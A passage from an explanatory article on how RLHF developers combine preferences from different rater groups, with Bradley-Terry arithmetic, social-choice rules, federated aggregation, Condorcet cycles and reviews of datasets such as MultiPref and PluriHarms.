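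### What more data can fix

More comparisons reduce random error. B's lead of 1.62 in the pooled data has a standard error of about 0.3 with 100 comparisons per pair, and about 0.03 with 10,000. But if the groups still divide the work the same way, the lead stays at 1.62, and the developer becomes more certain of an order that both groups reject.

More data would be enough if one set of Bradley-Terry scores described the whole pool of raters. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the best fit then recovers the correct percentage for every pair in the data, however unevenly the pairs occur. The comparisons still have to link the options. If raters compare A only with B and C only with D, the data don't determine how A should score against C. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (2026) explains that the accuracy of the fit across many options depends critically on the network of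 comparisons. Researchers first proved that all the scores converge to their true values when every pair occurs, then extended the result to some dense networks. Sparse or unbalanced designs are harder to analyse.

Disagreement usually rules out such a set of scores. Shirali and colleagues prove that a mixture of groups that each follow the Bradley-Terry model need not follow it as a whole. In an equal mixture of the two groups above, 60% prefer A to C and 50% prefer B to C, so a Bradley-Terry model would predict that 60% prefer A to B, but the groups' own scores imply 66%.

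The effects therefore call for different remedies:

| Problem | Effect of more data collected in the same way | What would address it |
|---|---|---|
| Random error in the scores | Shrinks | More comparisons |
| The fit rejects the majority's favourite | Remains | A different rule for combining preferences |
| The order depends on the pairs sampled | Remains | A deliberate choice of how often to compare each pair |
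| Uneven assignment reverses a shared preference | Remains | The same mix of groups for every pair |

Choosing how often to compare each pair makes the sampling explicit but not neutral. Even when every pair is compared equally often, the sampling depends on which responses are on the list, as the colour example shows when G joins R and B.

Unlimited comparisons also cannot show how strongly raters prefer one option to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two imaginary populations. In the first, half the raters value B 3 points more than A and half value it 1 point less, so B is better by 1 point on average. In the second, half value B 1 point more and half value it 3 points less, so B is worse by 1 point on average. If raters always choose the option they value more, both populations split 50–50, and no method that uses only their choices can distinguish the two populations.

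Information about the raters can make up for part of what pooling loses. Shirali and colleagues show that a modified version of DPO can partly correct for differences between raters if each comparison comes with a second one by the same person, even if the raters are anonymous.

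## Ways of combining groups of raters

A developer who doesn't want to pool every comparison has to decide what each group of raters contributes and how to combine the results. Some groups are chosen deliberately, such as national samples. Others result from how the work is organised, as when three raters judge the same pair and the dataset records only their majority choice.

| Group | What it passes on | What it leaves out |
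|---|---|---|
| Panel judging one pair | One majority label | How large the majority was |
| Pool of crowdworkers or experts | A label for each pair | Disagreement inside the pool |
| Demographic or national group | A share or score for each response | Differences among its members |
| Cluster inferred from choices | A reward model of its own | Raters who fit no cluster well |
| Site in federated training | Scores or model updates | The raw labels, and possibly the number of raters |

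### Panels that report one label

When several raters judge the same pair, the standard practice is to train on the majority's choice, according to *Diverging Preferences* (2024). The panel then works like a small electoral district, in that a 3–2 split produces the same label as a 5–0 one.

If every panel is a random sample of one large population, majority labels tend to exaggerate the preference between two responses without reversing it. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B. A panel of three chooses A if at least two of its members do, which has probability

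0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 64.8%

A Bradley-Terry fit to these labels puts A ahead by 0.61, while a fit to the individual choices gives 0.41. With panels of five, A wins 68.3% of the labels and leads by 0.77.

With three options, this exaggeration can change the order. In the colour example, where 60% of people rank blue first and everyone prefers red to green, a fit to individual choices puts red first. Panels of five choose blue over red 68.3% of the time and blue over green equally often, so blue's percentages total 136.6. Red gets 31.7% against blue and 100% against green, for a total of 131.7, so blue now comes first. With panels of three, red would still lead by 135.2 to 129.6. The order therefore depends on the number of raters per panel, which a developer may choose based on budget. Discarding margins helps the majority's favourite here because larger panels bring the fit closer to counting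 how many majority contests each option wins.

The alternative is to train the reward model on the share of the panel that preferred each response, which *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) calls a soft label. This amounts to training on every rater's label separately, so it preserves the size of the majority, but the network may still fail to learn it. *Diverging Preferences* reports that reward models predicted similar score gaps for disputed pairs and for pairs with high agreement, even after training on all the labels. One possible reason is that most prompts appear only once, so the network has to predict from the text which ones raters will disagree on.

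Panels with an even number of raters also need a rule for ties. In MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 comparisons, two crowdworkers and two experts judge each pair. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that the two experts disagree 50.1% of the time, so a tie-breaking rule would decide about half of the experts' "majority" labels. A rule that always favoured the response listed second would give that response about half of the labels from ties alone. *Whose Gold?* avoids ties by keeping only the pairs on which each group is unanimous, which removes the contested pairs.

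A single winner can also hide how much support the other responses had. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) had panels of three Malaysians mark each of three responses per prompt as acceptable or not, for 107 prompts. For 85 prompts (79%), at least two responses each had majority support. The response in position A was the single winner for 57 prompts, B for 36 and C for 14, yet majorities accepted A for 79 prompts, B for 80 and C for 73. Ties are frequent with only three raters, so part of A's lead may come from the tie-breaking rule.

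This evidence applies best to datasets that record only one preferred response. A reward model fitted to comparisons scores all three responses, and two acceptable ones can still differ in quality. Chua and colleagues did not train a reward model, so their study doesn't show how much a trained model would lose.

### Groups with names and groups found in the data

If the dataset records which group each rater belongs to, the developer can fit a separate reward model to each group's labels. If the developer pools the labels instead, the sizes of the groups still affect the resulting model. In MultiPref, experts provide half of the labels by design, regardless of their share of the model's eventual users.

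Demographic groups overlap, which complicates counting each group once. *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) uses an American opinion survey with groups such as men, Republicans, Protestants and people in the South. One respondent can belong to all four, so an average over the groups counts that person's opinions four times. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025) warns that majority votes and averages can also erase minority views within each group.

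A developer without such categories can infer groups from the choices themselves. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, do this with a version of expectation-maximisation, an algorithm that alternates between two steps:

1. Assign each rater to whichever of several reward models best predicts that rater's choices.
2. Refit each reward model to the raters assigned to it, then repeat.

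Clustering raters by their comparisons requires no demographic data, but the dataset must show which comparisons came from the same person, and the developer must choose the number of clusters. A rater who agrees with one cluster about tone and another about length is still assigned to only one of them. In a test with 60 simulated raters, drawn equally from two groups with different preferences, the algorithm sorted all of them correctly after four rounds, though real raters may not divide so cleanly.

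### One set of raters, two winners

Suppose three groups of 100 raters compare A with B. A has 99 supporters in group 1, 25 in group 2 and 25 in group 3.

| Rule | Calculation | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Pool all comparisons | 149 of 300 (49.7%) prefer A | B |
| Take the majority of groups | One group prefers A, two prefer B | B |
| Average the group scores | A leads by 0.80 | A |
| Maximise the worst-off group's centred score | A's lowest score is −0.55, B's is −2.30 | A |

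The first two rules agree, so this is not a referendum paradox. The third rule fits a Bradley-Terry model to each group and averages the results. A's lead is ln(99/1), or 4.60, in group 1 and ln(25/75), or −1.10, in each of the others. A's average lead is therefore (4.60 − 1.10 − 1.10)/3 = 0.80.

A wins this average because the logistic scale stretches differences between percentages near 0 and 100. A rise in support from 50% to 51% adds 0.04 to A's lead in a group, while a rise from 98% to 99% adds 0.70. If support in group 1 were 90%, the average would be zero. If it were 100%, the fitted lead would be infinite unless the developer penalised large scores, so the average depends heavily on whether even one rater there dissents. In the pooled count, A would only tie even if group 1 supported it unanimously.

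Whether group 1 deserves this influence depends on how strongly its members feel, which comparisons alone cannot show. If 99 people each prefer A slightly but with perfect consistency, the score measures their agreement, but averaging treats it as strength of preference.

There is only weak evidence so far for the obvious remedy of asking raters how strongly they feel. *ResponseRank* (2025) tested it on MultiPref, whose raters marked each preference as slight or clear. Using those marks improved accuracy on a standard test of reward models by 0.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

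The choice between the rules also affects how strongly the trained model favours an answer. The pooled fit puts B ahead by only 0.013. With the penalty used earlier for red and blue (β = 0.1), a policy that started with equal odds would give B about 53% of the time. With the average score, it would give A more than 99.9% of the time. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) warns that later training can magnify small aggregation errors, and a weaker penalty would also magnify B's small lead.

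### Weights and zero points

The example gives the groups equal weight, but changing the weights affects each rule differently. In the pooled count, A would win by 152 to 151 if group 1 had three more raters who all preferred A. Under the majority-of-groups rule, A would win only if group 1 had more than half of the total weight. With average scores, A wins as long as group 1 has more than 19.3% of the weight. The worst-off rule doesn't use weights, so the size of a group makes no difference to how much it counts.

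The worst-off rule compares one group's score with another's, so it depends on where each group's scale has its zero. Raters' comparisons alone cannot fix the zero, because they depend only on differences between scores. The choice of zero doesn't affect which option has the higher average, because moving one group's zero changes the totals of A and B equally.

"Centred" means that each group's scores for A and B add up to zero. Group 1 then gives A 2.30 and B −2.30, while the other groups give A −0.55 and B 0.55. The lowest score for A is −0.55, and the lowest for B is −2.30. Other conventions give different results.

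| Where each group's zero lies | A's lowest score | B's lowest score | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midway between A and B | −0.55 | −2.30 | A |
| At B | −1.10 | 0 | B |
| At the group's favourite | −1.10 | −4.60 | A |
| At the option the group likes less | 0 | 0 | Tie |

Setting B to zero would make sense if B were the existing behaviour and the aim were to leave no group worse off than before. Setting each group's favourite to zero measures what the group gives up. The data cannot be used to choose between these purposes.

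With two options and centred scores, the rule always picks the option preferred by the group with the most one-sided vote. If 50 groups preferred B by 98% and one group preferred A by 99%, A would win. This is a strange result for a rule meant to protect the worst off. It happens because the rule counts near-unanimity as a large potential loss.

### Maximising the worst-off group's reward

Chakraborty and colleagues brought the worst-off rule into RLHF from the egalitarian tradition in social choice, which judges a society by its least fortunate member. They first observe that a pooled preference rate is an average of the group rates, weighted by each group's share of the data. They then prove a lower bound on how far the resulting policy falls short of the best policy for a given group. The bound rises as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the data shrinks.

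Their alternative trains one policy on several reward models. At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest expected reward under the current policy and updates the policy to increase that group's reward. The lowest-reward group can change from step to step.

The rule thus applies to a policy, which can vary its answers, and this changes the result in the three-group example. With centred scores and no penalty for departing from the starting model, the best policy gives A and B half of the time each. Every group then has an expected score of zero, and any shift towards one answer pushes some group below zero. The best policy gives A 81% of the time if zero is set at each group's favourite, and 19% of the time if it is set at the option each group likes less.

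In their larger experiments, Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate raters with different tastes. They first varied the proportions of two groups and measured how well a single reward model predicted each group's choices.

| Ratio of groups | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 60.8% |
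| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 58.8% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 56.8% |

The last column, total accuracy, gives both groups equal weight. If the groups were weighted by size, accuracy at ten to one would be about 68.9%, almost the same as with groups of equal size. A developer who checked only overall accuracy on data with the same mix of raters would therefore not notice that the pooled model had become less accurate for the minority.

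They then trained policies and had GPT-4 compare their answers with those of the original model, the 7-billion-parameter Tulu 2. On one pair of groups, the policy trained with the worst-off rule won 57.5% of comparisons by the first group's standards and 60% by the second's. The policy trained on pooled data with a ten-to-one ratio won 55.1% and 45.1%. Here the minority gained without a loss to the majority, but the test used only 50 prompts.

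In a smaller experiment with film reviews, 80% of the data favoured positive reviews and 20% favoured short ones. Training on the pooled data produced positive but long reviews, while the worst-off rule produced reviews that were both positive and short. Such reviews satisfy both groups, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when one group can gain only if another loses.

### Training across separate sites

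In federated training, groups keep their raw data on their own computers and send only scores or model updates to a central server. This protects privacy, but the server cannot recount the labels. Many federated methods learn one model for everybody, which tends to average the groups' preferences, according to *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026).

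*A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, December 2025) compared four ways of combining the scores. It used 2,554 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's international surveys and treated each country as one site. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, answered each question either by predicting the share of people who would choose each option or by ranking the options. Each site then scored the answer against its country's predicted opinions and returned the score.

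The server took the minimum, maximum or average of these scores, or used adaptive weights that give more weight to countries whose past scores were low. With the researchers' settings, a country with a past score of 0.6 gets about seven times the weight of one with 0.8. If the countries' scores are similar, with a fairness index of at least 0.9 out of 1, the adaptive rule uses a plain average.

The rules differed most on the ranking task. The scores below give credit for each option the model puts in the correct position, with more credit for higher positions.

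| Method | Fairness index | Average score | Worst country's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning only | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Minimum | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Maximum | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Average | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Adaptive weights | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.45 |

Adaptive weights produced the highest average and the most even scores, but the worst-scoring country did slightly better under plain averaging than under adaptive weights. Srewa and colleagues say in their discussion that adaptive weights also gave the best worst-country score, about 0.61, but their table lists that figure as the average. The minimum rule produced the lowest worst-country score, even though it is designed to raise that score, possibly because the model learns from only one country in each update.

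The rules differed little on the prediction task. When the server used one common measure of distance between the predicted and actual shares, the fairness index was 0.98 or 0.99 under every rule. The index was already 0.98 after ordinary fine-tuning, which is above the threshold at which the adaptive rule reverts to averaging, so the adaptive rule was probably averaging for most of that run.

The same team's *APPA*, published in April 2026, raises the threshold to 0.99 and adds the American survey and two more model families. Adaptive weights improved the worst group's score by up to 28% over averaging. They usually had a higher average score than the minimum rule, but not for the smallest model's predictions on the American survey, where the minimum rule averaged 0.823 and adaptive weights averaged 0.780.

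*APPA* also shows that training on majority labels can make a model worse at ranking answers. Before the federated stage, Srewa and colleagues fine-tuned each model on the most common answer across all groups. For one model, this reduced the average ranking score from 0.461 to 0.339 and the worst group's from 0.434 to 0.329. A model trained only on the most popular answer learns little about how to order the rest.

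Both studies measure how well small models reproduce survey opinions, which they estimate with another model. The results are useful evidence about how combining scores works, but they may not apply to advice on contested questions. An answer that predicts a range of opinions can partly satisfy every country at once, while advice may leave less room for compromise.

### What a simulation can show

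In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) used an August 2026 simulation to test separate reward models. They programmed three groups of 20 raters to prefer concise, detailed and technical answers, respectively. Raters followed their group's preference 80% to 85% of the time. The 60 raters made 971 comparisons across 20 prompts.

The researchers fitted one reward model to all the data, then sorted the comparisons into three clusters and fitted a model to each. They tested both methods on raters whose choices they had held back.

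| Inferred cluster | One reward model | Separate reward models |
|---|---|---|
| First | 41.2% | 68.8% |
| Second | 56.2% | 63.5% |
| Third | 40.3% | 73.1% |
| Overall | 46.9% | 67.9% |

The gap between the best and worst clusters fell from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. Gopinadh and colleagues attribute the original gap to a dominant majority and label the second cluster accordingly. But they created three equal-sized groups, so the design can't show a large group outvoting a small one. The clusters matched the programmed groups only moderately, with an agreement score of 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

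The single model did slightly worse than guessing, which would be right half of the time. If the held-back quarter of raters supplied a quarter of the comparisons, each cluster's accuracy was measured on about 80 comparisons and has a standard error of five or six points. The overall improvement of 21 points is too large to be due to chance, but chance might explain the narrowing of the gap.

In a simulation, unlike with real data, researchers know every rater's true group and can check whether a method recovers it. They can show that, under stated conditions, a single reward model fails some groups and separate models do better, but not how often real raters form such groups. In this simulation, each cluster keeps its own reward model and no policy is trained, so the groups never have to compromise. A developer who wants one model for everyone would still need a rule for combining the three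 reward models.

### Who may draw the groups

The rules disagree even for fixed groups, and groups are seldom fixed in advance. A developer may know each rater's country, language, age and employer, and could divide the raters by any of these. For example, the same 300 raters, of whom 149 prefer A, can be divided into three groups of 100 in different ways.

| A's supporters in each group | Pooled count | Majority of groups | Average score | Worst-off group, centred |
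|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99, 25, 25 | B | B | A | A |
| 60, 60, 29 | B | A | B | B |
| 50, 50, 49 | B | B | B | B |

Only the pooled count is unaffected by how raters are grouped. Under each of the other rules, whoever draws the groups can choose the winner without changing any comparisons. The worst-off rule cannot be manipulated by splitting a group into parts with identical preferences. Merging groups 2 and 3 in the first row would also leave its choice unchanged, but the majority-of-groups rule would then produce a tie.

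Whether a way of dividing raters into groups is legitimate depends on why the developer consults them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. They may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide. They may provide evidence about a fact or about what a community believes. Or they may have authority, as representatives of the public, to decide how the system should behave.

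If raters stand in for the designers, Coyne sees little reason to weight groups of raters. His main example is InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. Its developers wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences, and they selected raters partly by how well the raters agreed with their own judgements. When raters have this role, disagreement between raters from two countries suggests that someone has misunderstood the designers. Fitting a separate reward model to each country's raters could help locate the misunderstanding, but clearer instructions would correct it better than new weights.

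When raters judge a question of fact, a majority label can be more accurate than a single rater's label. If three independent raters each have a 60% chance of being right, their majority is right 64.8% of the time, by the same arithmetic that exaggerated a preference earlier. Groups matter here if their members know different things. People whom a response might harm may recognise harm that others miss, which is a reason to include them and consider their ratings separately.

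If the aim is to learn what a community believes, the share of raters on each side matters, and a majority label discards it. Coyne argues that, for this purpose, the sample of raters should represent the community. If it doesn't, weighting by group can correct it.

The case for grouping is strongest when raters have authority as a kind of miniature legislature. Coyne treats majority rule as a natural starting point for such a body, but notes that a minority may deserve more influence than its numbers give it. This is the federalist's argument again, and it applies only to groups with a claim to separate representation. It is unclear whether an algorithmic cluster has such a claim, since its members may all prefer short answers without seeing themselves as a group or having chosen a representative.

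Different aspects of a response may call for different ways of judging them. Coyne suggests leaving style largely to the designers, consulting experts about medical doses, surveying the community about offensive language, and giving authority over political controversies to representatives of the public. He therefore recommends collecting these judgements separately. A developer could then give national groups a formal weight on political questions without letting them vote on drug doses.

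Authority also requires independence from the designers, which is difficult if they choose the groups. Coyne's example of the authority model is "jury learning", in which the practitioner decides which groups should determine a prediction and in what proportions. But a practitioner who can try several juries and keep the most convenient one has not given up any control. Coyne also warns that developers may appear to share responsibility with raters while keeping most of the power. Fixing the groups, their weights and the zero point before collecting any comparisons would remove the easiest way to do this, and letting someone outside the company choose the groups would limit the developers' control further.

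## What has been measured in rater data

Researchers have estimated how often majority cycles occur among voters. In rater data, they have mostly tested whether changing the pool of raters changes the labels or rankings.

### Cycles among random rankings

The simplest estimate of how often cycles occur extends impartial culture to more than two options by assuming that each voter is equally likely to hold any ranking. Three voters ranking three options can produce 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 profiles. A cycle occurs when the three voters hold ABC, BCA and CAB, one each, or ACB, CBA and BAC, one each. Each set can be distributed among the voters in six ways, so 12 of the 216 profiles (5.6%) are cyclic.

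Adding voters raises this rate only slightly. With many voters, the margins of A over B, B over C and C over A behave like three normally distributed quantities. Any two of them have a correlation of −1/3, because only a third of the rankings that put A above B also put B above C. A cycle occurs when all three margins have the same sign, which has probability

1/4 − (3/(2π)) × arcsin(1/3) = 8.77%

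Adding options has a much larger effect. In simulations with 25 voters, 8.4% of profiles have no Condorcet winner with three options, 24.2% with five and 47.5% with ten. A profile with a Condorcet winner may still contain a cycle among the other options, which matters for a reward model. With ten options, any three have the same 8.4% chance of forming a cycle, so on average about 10 of the 120 possible trios are cyclic.

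### Cycles in real elections

Real electorates produce far fewer cycles than random rankings would. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet’s paradox*, used surveys taken after 253 national elections in 59 countries. Respondents rated up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale, and the researchers converted the ratings into rankings and counted every head-to-head contest. If voters ranked at random, at least 22 of these elections should have lacked a Condorcet winner because of a cycle. Only the Peruvian presidential election of 2011 did, and weighting the respondents to correct for under-represented groups removed that cycle. In four elections, there was a Condorcet winner but a cycle among the options it beat.

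One explanation is that political preferences have a common structure. Suppose parties A, B and C lie on a line from left to right, and nobody ranks B last. Anyone who prefers A to B must rank the parties ABC. If a majority prefers A to B, the same majority prefers A to C, so A is the Condorcet winner. The same argument applies to C, and if neither A nor C beats B, no cycle is possible. Cycles can be rare even when preferences do not fit this pattern perfectly.

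Reward data may not have the same rate of cycles, partly because raters often work in small panels, and cycles are more common in small electorates. Andrew Myers, who runs an online service for ranked polls, found cycles in 17% of non-political polls with at least 10 votes, but only 1.2% of those with at least 300.

AI responses also differ along more than one dimension. In a sample of disputed pairs from MultiPref, *Diverging Preferences* attributes 38% of the disagreements at least partly to length, 20% to format and 20% to prompts that raters could interpret in different ways. If raters cared only about length, and each preferred responses closer to their own ideal length, their majorities would not form a cycle. Majorities can form a cycle when raters weigh length against format and content differently.

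### More responses, not more raters

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows. They assume that at least three raters each hold a strict ranking of n responses and that these rankings are independent random draws. The rankings may all be equally likely, or they may follow a Luce model, in which each response has a positive weight. This model builds a ranking from the top, choosing each next response with probability proportional to its weight. The weights must stay between two fixed positive bounds. In either case, the probability of at least one cycle is no less than

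1 − c₁ × exp(−c₂ × n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants.

A bound of the same form holds for three raters with random rankings. The responses can be split into k trios, with no response in more than one. Each trio is cyclic with probability 1/18, independently of the others, so the chance that none is cyclic is (17/18)^k. The probability of a cycle is therefore at least 43.5% with 30 responses, 84.8% with 99 and 99.7% with 300.

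The theorem says that a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows, not the number of raters. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) wrongly cites it as proof that this happens "as the annotator pool grows". With three responses and random rankings, the probability of a cycle rises only from 5.6% with three raters to 8.8% with an unlimited number.

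More raters can make a cycle less likely. If responses A, B and C have weights of 3, 2 and 1 in a Luce model, the majority preferences of three raters form a cycle with probability 1/30, or 3.3%. In a large pool, about 60% prefer A to B, 67% B to C and 75% A to C, so the probability of a cycle approaches zero as the pool grows.

The theorem gives little information about how badly a reward model would perform. Liu and colleagues count a reward model as capturing the raters' preferences only if it agrees with the majority on every pair of responses. With 300 responses there are 44,850 pairs, and a single cyclic trio makes agreement on all of them impossible. A model could therefore fail this test and still agree with the majority on almost every pair.

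The bounds on the weights also exclude very bad responses. If no weight is more than ten times another, each rater would have at least a 1 in 11 chance of preferring gibberish to an excellent answer. The assumption is more plausible when the many responses come from one model and are similar in quality.

They also find that, with three raters and n responses, the probability that a Condorcet winner exists shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so quadrupling the number of responses roughly halves it. A developer looking for the best of many sampled responses may therefore find that, for every response, a majority prefers some other one. This result assumes the same random rankings, so it does not establish how often this happens with real raters.

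### Why a poor fit is not a count of cycles

Dong and colleagues also ran experiments on preference data. A reward model represents each response as a list of numbers before scoring it. If the list is short, different responses may get the same numbers and therefore the same score, which hides any disagreement about their order. A longer list separates the responses but may reveal preferences that no set of scores can match.

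In tests on people's ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi types, and judgments of chatbot answers from the MT-Bench benchmark, the error from merging different responses fell as the representations became more detailed, while the error from incompatible preferences rose. The total error was often smallest at an intermediate level of detail.

The error is positive whenever the percentages depart from the Bradley-Terry model, even if the majorities are consistent, so the rising error doesn't measure how many cycles there are. For example, if 75% prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C and 60% prefer A to C, the majorities are consistent but the error is still positive.

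Counting cycles directly also requires care, because chance can create them when different raters judge each pair. Suppose 60% of a large population prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 60% prefer A to C, so the majority ranking is A, B, C. If a separate panel of five randomly chosen raters judges each pair, each panel's majority matches the population's with probability 68.3%. The three results then form a cycle with probability 0.683 × 0.317, or about 21.7%.

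If raters chose at random, a quarter of trios of options would be cyclic, because two of the eight possible sets of results are cycles. Sparse comparisons could therefore show many cycles even if the population has none. Having the same raters judge all three pairs would make a count of cycles more informative, though a small panel could still misrepresent the population.

Liu and colleagues' result concerns random rankings, and the main experiments by Dong and colleagues measure fitting errors. Neither shows how often real raters' majority preferences form cycles over AI responses.

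### One AI judge with several orderings

A single AI model can also produce cyclic preferences. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven models with public weights to compare every pair of items on lists of 50. Two tasks asked factual questions about which city has more people and which isotope has the longer half-life. The others asked which joke was funnier and which of two people a runaway car should hit. The researchers varied the wording of the questions and the order of the items.

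They first tested whether one noisy ranking could explain the choices. In such a ranking, each item has a single score, and the same kind of random noise affects every choice. If a model chooses A over B 60% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, it must then choose A over C at least 70% of the time. In nearly every combination of model and task, violations of this condition were too large to attribute to chance.

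Choosing A over C 65% of the time would be a violation without being a cycle, but cycles also occurred. GPT-OSS 20B, an OpenAI model, more often chose to hit a male athlete than a male executive, a male executive than an old woman, and an old woman than a male athlete.

Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of several Bradley-Terry orderings, as if the model picked one of them at random before each answer. In most cases, the mixture predicted held-out comparisons at least as well as a single ordering. The number of orderings varied widely, and one was enough in 9 of the 28 combinations of model and task.

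Human answers to the car dilemma also split into three orderings. The largest, with 59% of the weight, gives priority to saving children and pregnant women. The second, with 26%, puts doctors and executives ahead of them. A single aggregate ranking would hide this disagreement.

If an AI judge works this way, its repeated answers resemble ballots from several voters more than copies of one ballot. They can form a majority cycle even if every ordering in the mixture is consistent.

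However, the orderings may not represent different values. On city populations, DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver third in two orderings and 41st in its dominant one, which looks more like a persistent factual error than a difference of opinion. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that noise shared between comparisons could produce a similar pattern, and they have no independent evidence that the fitted orderings correspond to anything inside the models.

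### Replacing crowdworkers with experts

*Whose Gold?* examined how much the labels in MultiPref depend on whether crowdworkers or experts provide them. It compared the labels for the 2,885 pairs of responses on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts agreed with each other. For 23.6% of these pairs, the crowdworkers' label differed from the experts'. Some differences involved a tie, but for 9.2% of the pairs the two groups chose opposite winners.

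Across all 10,461 pairs, the share with opposite winners ranges from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on how the analyst resolves disagreements within each group.

Some reversals would occur even if crowdworkers and experts had the same preferences. Suppose, ignoring ties, that every rater independently chooses the generally preferred response 82% of the time. A group of two raters would then unanimously choose that response 67% of the time and the other response 3% of the time. When both groups are unanimous, they would disagree about 9% of the time, close to the observed rate.

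The existing labels allow a more informative comparison, using only the pairs on which the four raters split two to two. If expertise made no difference, the two crowdworkers would agree with each other on about a third of these pairs. A larger share would be evidence that the two groups judge differently.

*Whose Gold?* has other evidence of a difference, though it doesn't make this comparison. Three AI judges agreed with the crowdworkers' majority more often than with the experts', by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. Noisier expert labels could also lower agreement with the experts, although the paper finds that differences in the judges' own reliability don't fit a simple noise explanation.

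### When the rankings stay the same

Despite these differences, crowdworkers and experts ranked the six AI models in MultiPref in the same order. The reversals partly cancelled out when *Whose Gold?* averaged them into win rates. Replacing experts with crowdworkers changed each model's win rate by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points.

Judgments from MT-Bench gave the same result. The benchmark's authors and recruited experts chose opposite winners for 8.5% of the 246 comparisons where each group agreed internally, but ranked the six models in the same order.

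A longer list would have smaller gaps. *Whose Gold?* estimates an 86% chance that the same change of raters would reorder at least two of ten models. The calculation spaces the models evenly over the range of win rates in MultiPref, so neighbours are 2.2 points apart. The difference between two models' shifts has a standard deviation of 2.6 points, which gives each neighbouring pair about a 19.5% chance of changing places. If the nine neighbouring pairs are independent, the chance of at least one change is

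1 − 0.805⁹ = 86%

*Whose Gold?* supports this extrapolation by applying the method to six evenly spaced models, which gives a 28% chance of a change, the same as resampling the actual data. But the six real models aren't evenly spaced. Two of them are only 0.8 points apart, and the method gives that pair alone a 38% chance of changing places. The method therefore overestimates the probability for the real list, and may do the same for ten models. Tighter clustering among leading models would raise the true figure.

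Even if the 86% figure is accurate, the change might affect only two nearly equal models. The differences on individual pairs could matter more for training, because a reward model learns from each comparison rather than from the final ranking. *Whose Gold?* did not train a reward model to test this.

### Keeping only the more consistent raters

Another way to change the pool is to remove raters whose judgments appear unstable. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. They measured how much each rater's scores varied within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, compared with random sets of that rater's scores. They split the raters into two groups at the median of this measure.

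For each prompt, researchers repeatedly sampled five raters and used a threshold of 50 to decide whether the majority considered it harmful. Compared with sampling from the full pool, using only the more consistent raters flipped the majority label for 17 prompts, and using only the less consistent raters flipped it for 11.

The paper's main result is that filtering out the inconsistent raters changes 18.6% of the majority labels. That percentage matches either 17 changes among about 91 prompts or all 28 changes among about 150. If there were about 150 prompts, keeping only the more consistent raters changed 17 labels, or about 11%.

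The measure may also count a reasonable distinction as inconsistency. Two prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in severity, and a rater who scores them 20 and 90 will appear less consistent than one who scores both 90. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of raters gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average. Removing the less consistent half therefore removes many of the more permissive raters as well as any noise, and either effect could explain the flipped labels.

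Repeated judgments are better evidence of instability. In PRISM, another dataset of ratings, one person scored the same polite reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. PluriHarms identified three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words. A rater's two scores for a pair differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases.

The greeting is an extreme example, and whether two prompts are equivalent is partly a matter of interpretation. But if some raters' choices change from day to day, a difference between two groups might disappear when the same people repeat the task.

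### Testing a change of groups

Replacing crowdworkers with experts or removing inconsistent raters changes whose choices are counted, and that alone can change the direct count. A referendum paradox occurs when two ways of counting the same choices by the same raters give different outcomes, so neither result is an example of one.

The studies of crowdworkers and experts, consistent raters, and AI judges did not compare a two-stage count with a direct count by the same rule. Neither did the federated and simulated studies, which tested ways of serving groups. This evidence therefore leaves open how often grouping changes the order of three or more responses in real reward data.

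A direct test needs the following labels:

- judgments of at least three responses to each prompt;
- choices by the same raters on every pair of those responses, or complete rankings;
- an identifier that links all of a rater's choices;
- each rater's group, such as language or employer, recorded before the analysis.

Several existing datasets meet some of these requirements.

| Dataset | What it provides | What limits the test |
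|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Four raters for each pair of responses | Each record compares only two responses |
| HelpSteer2 | Three to five raters for each pair | Each record compares only two responses |
| PRISM | Ratings of responses in conversations | No two people rate the same conversation |
| PluriHarms | Harm scores from 100 people | The options are prompts, not responses |
| Sushi | Rankings by many people | The options are not AI outputs |

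*Diverging Preferences* released the individual annotations for MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Researchers can use them to recount a panel's vote on one pair, but not to look for cycles.

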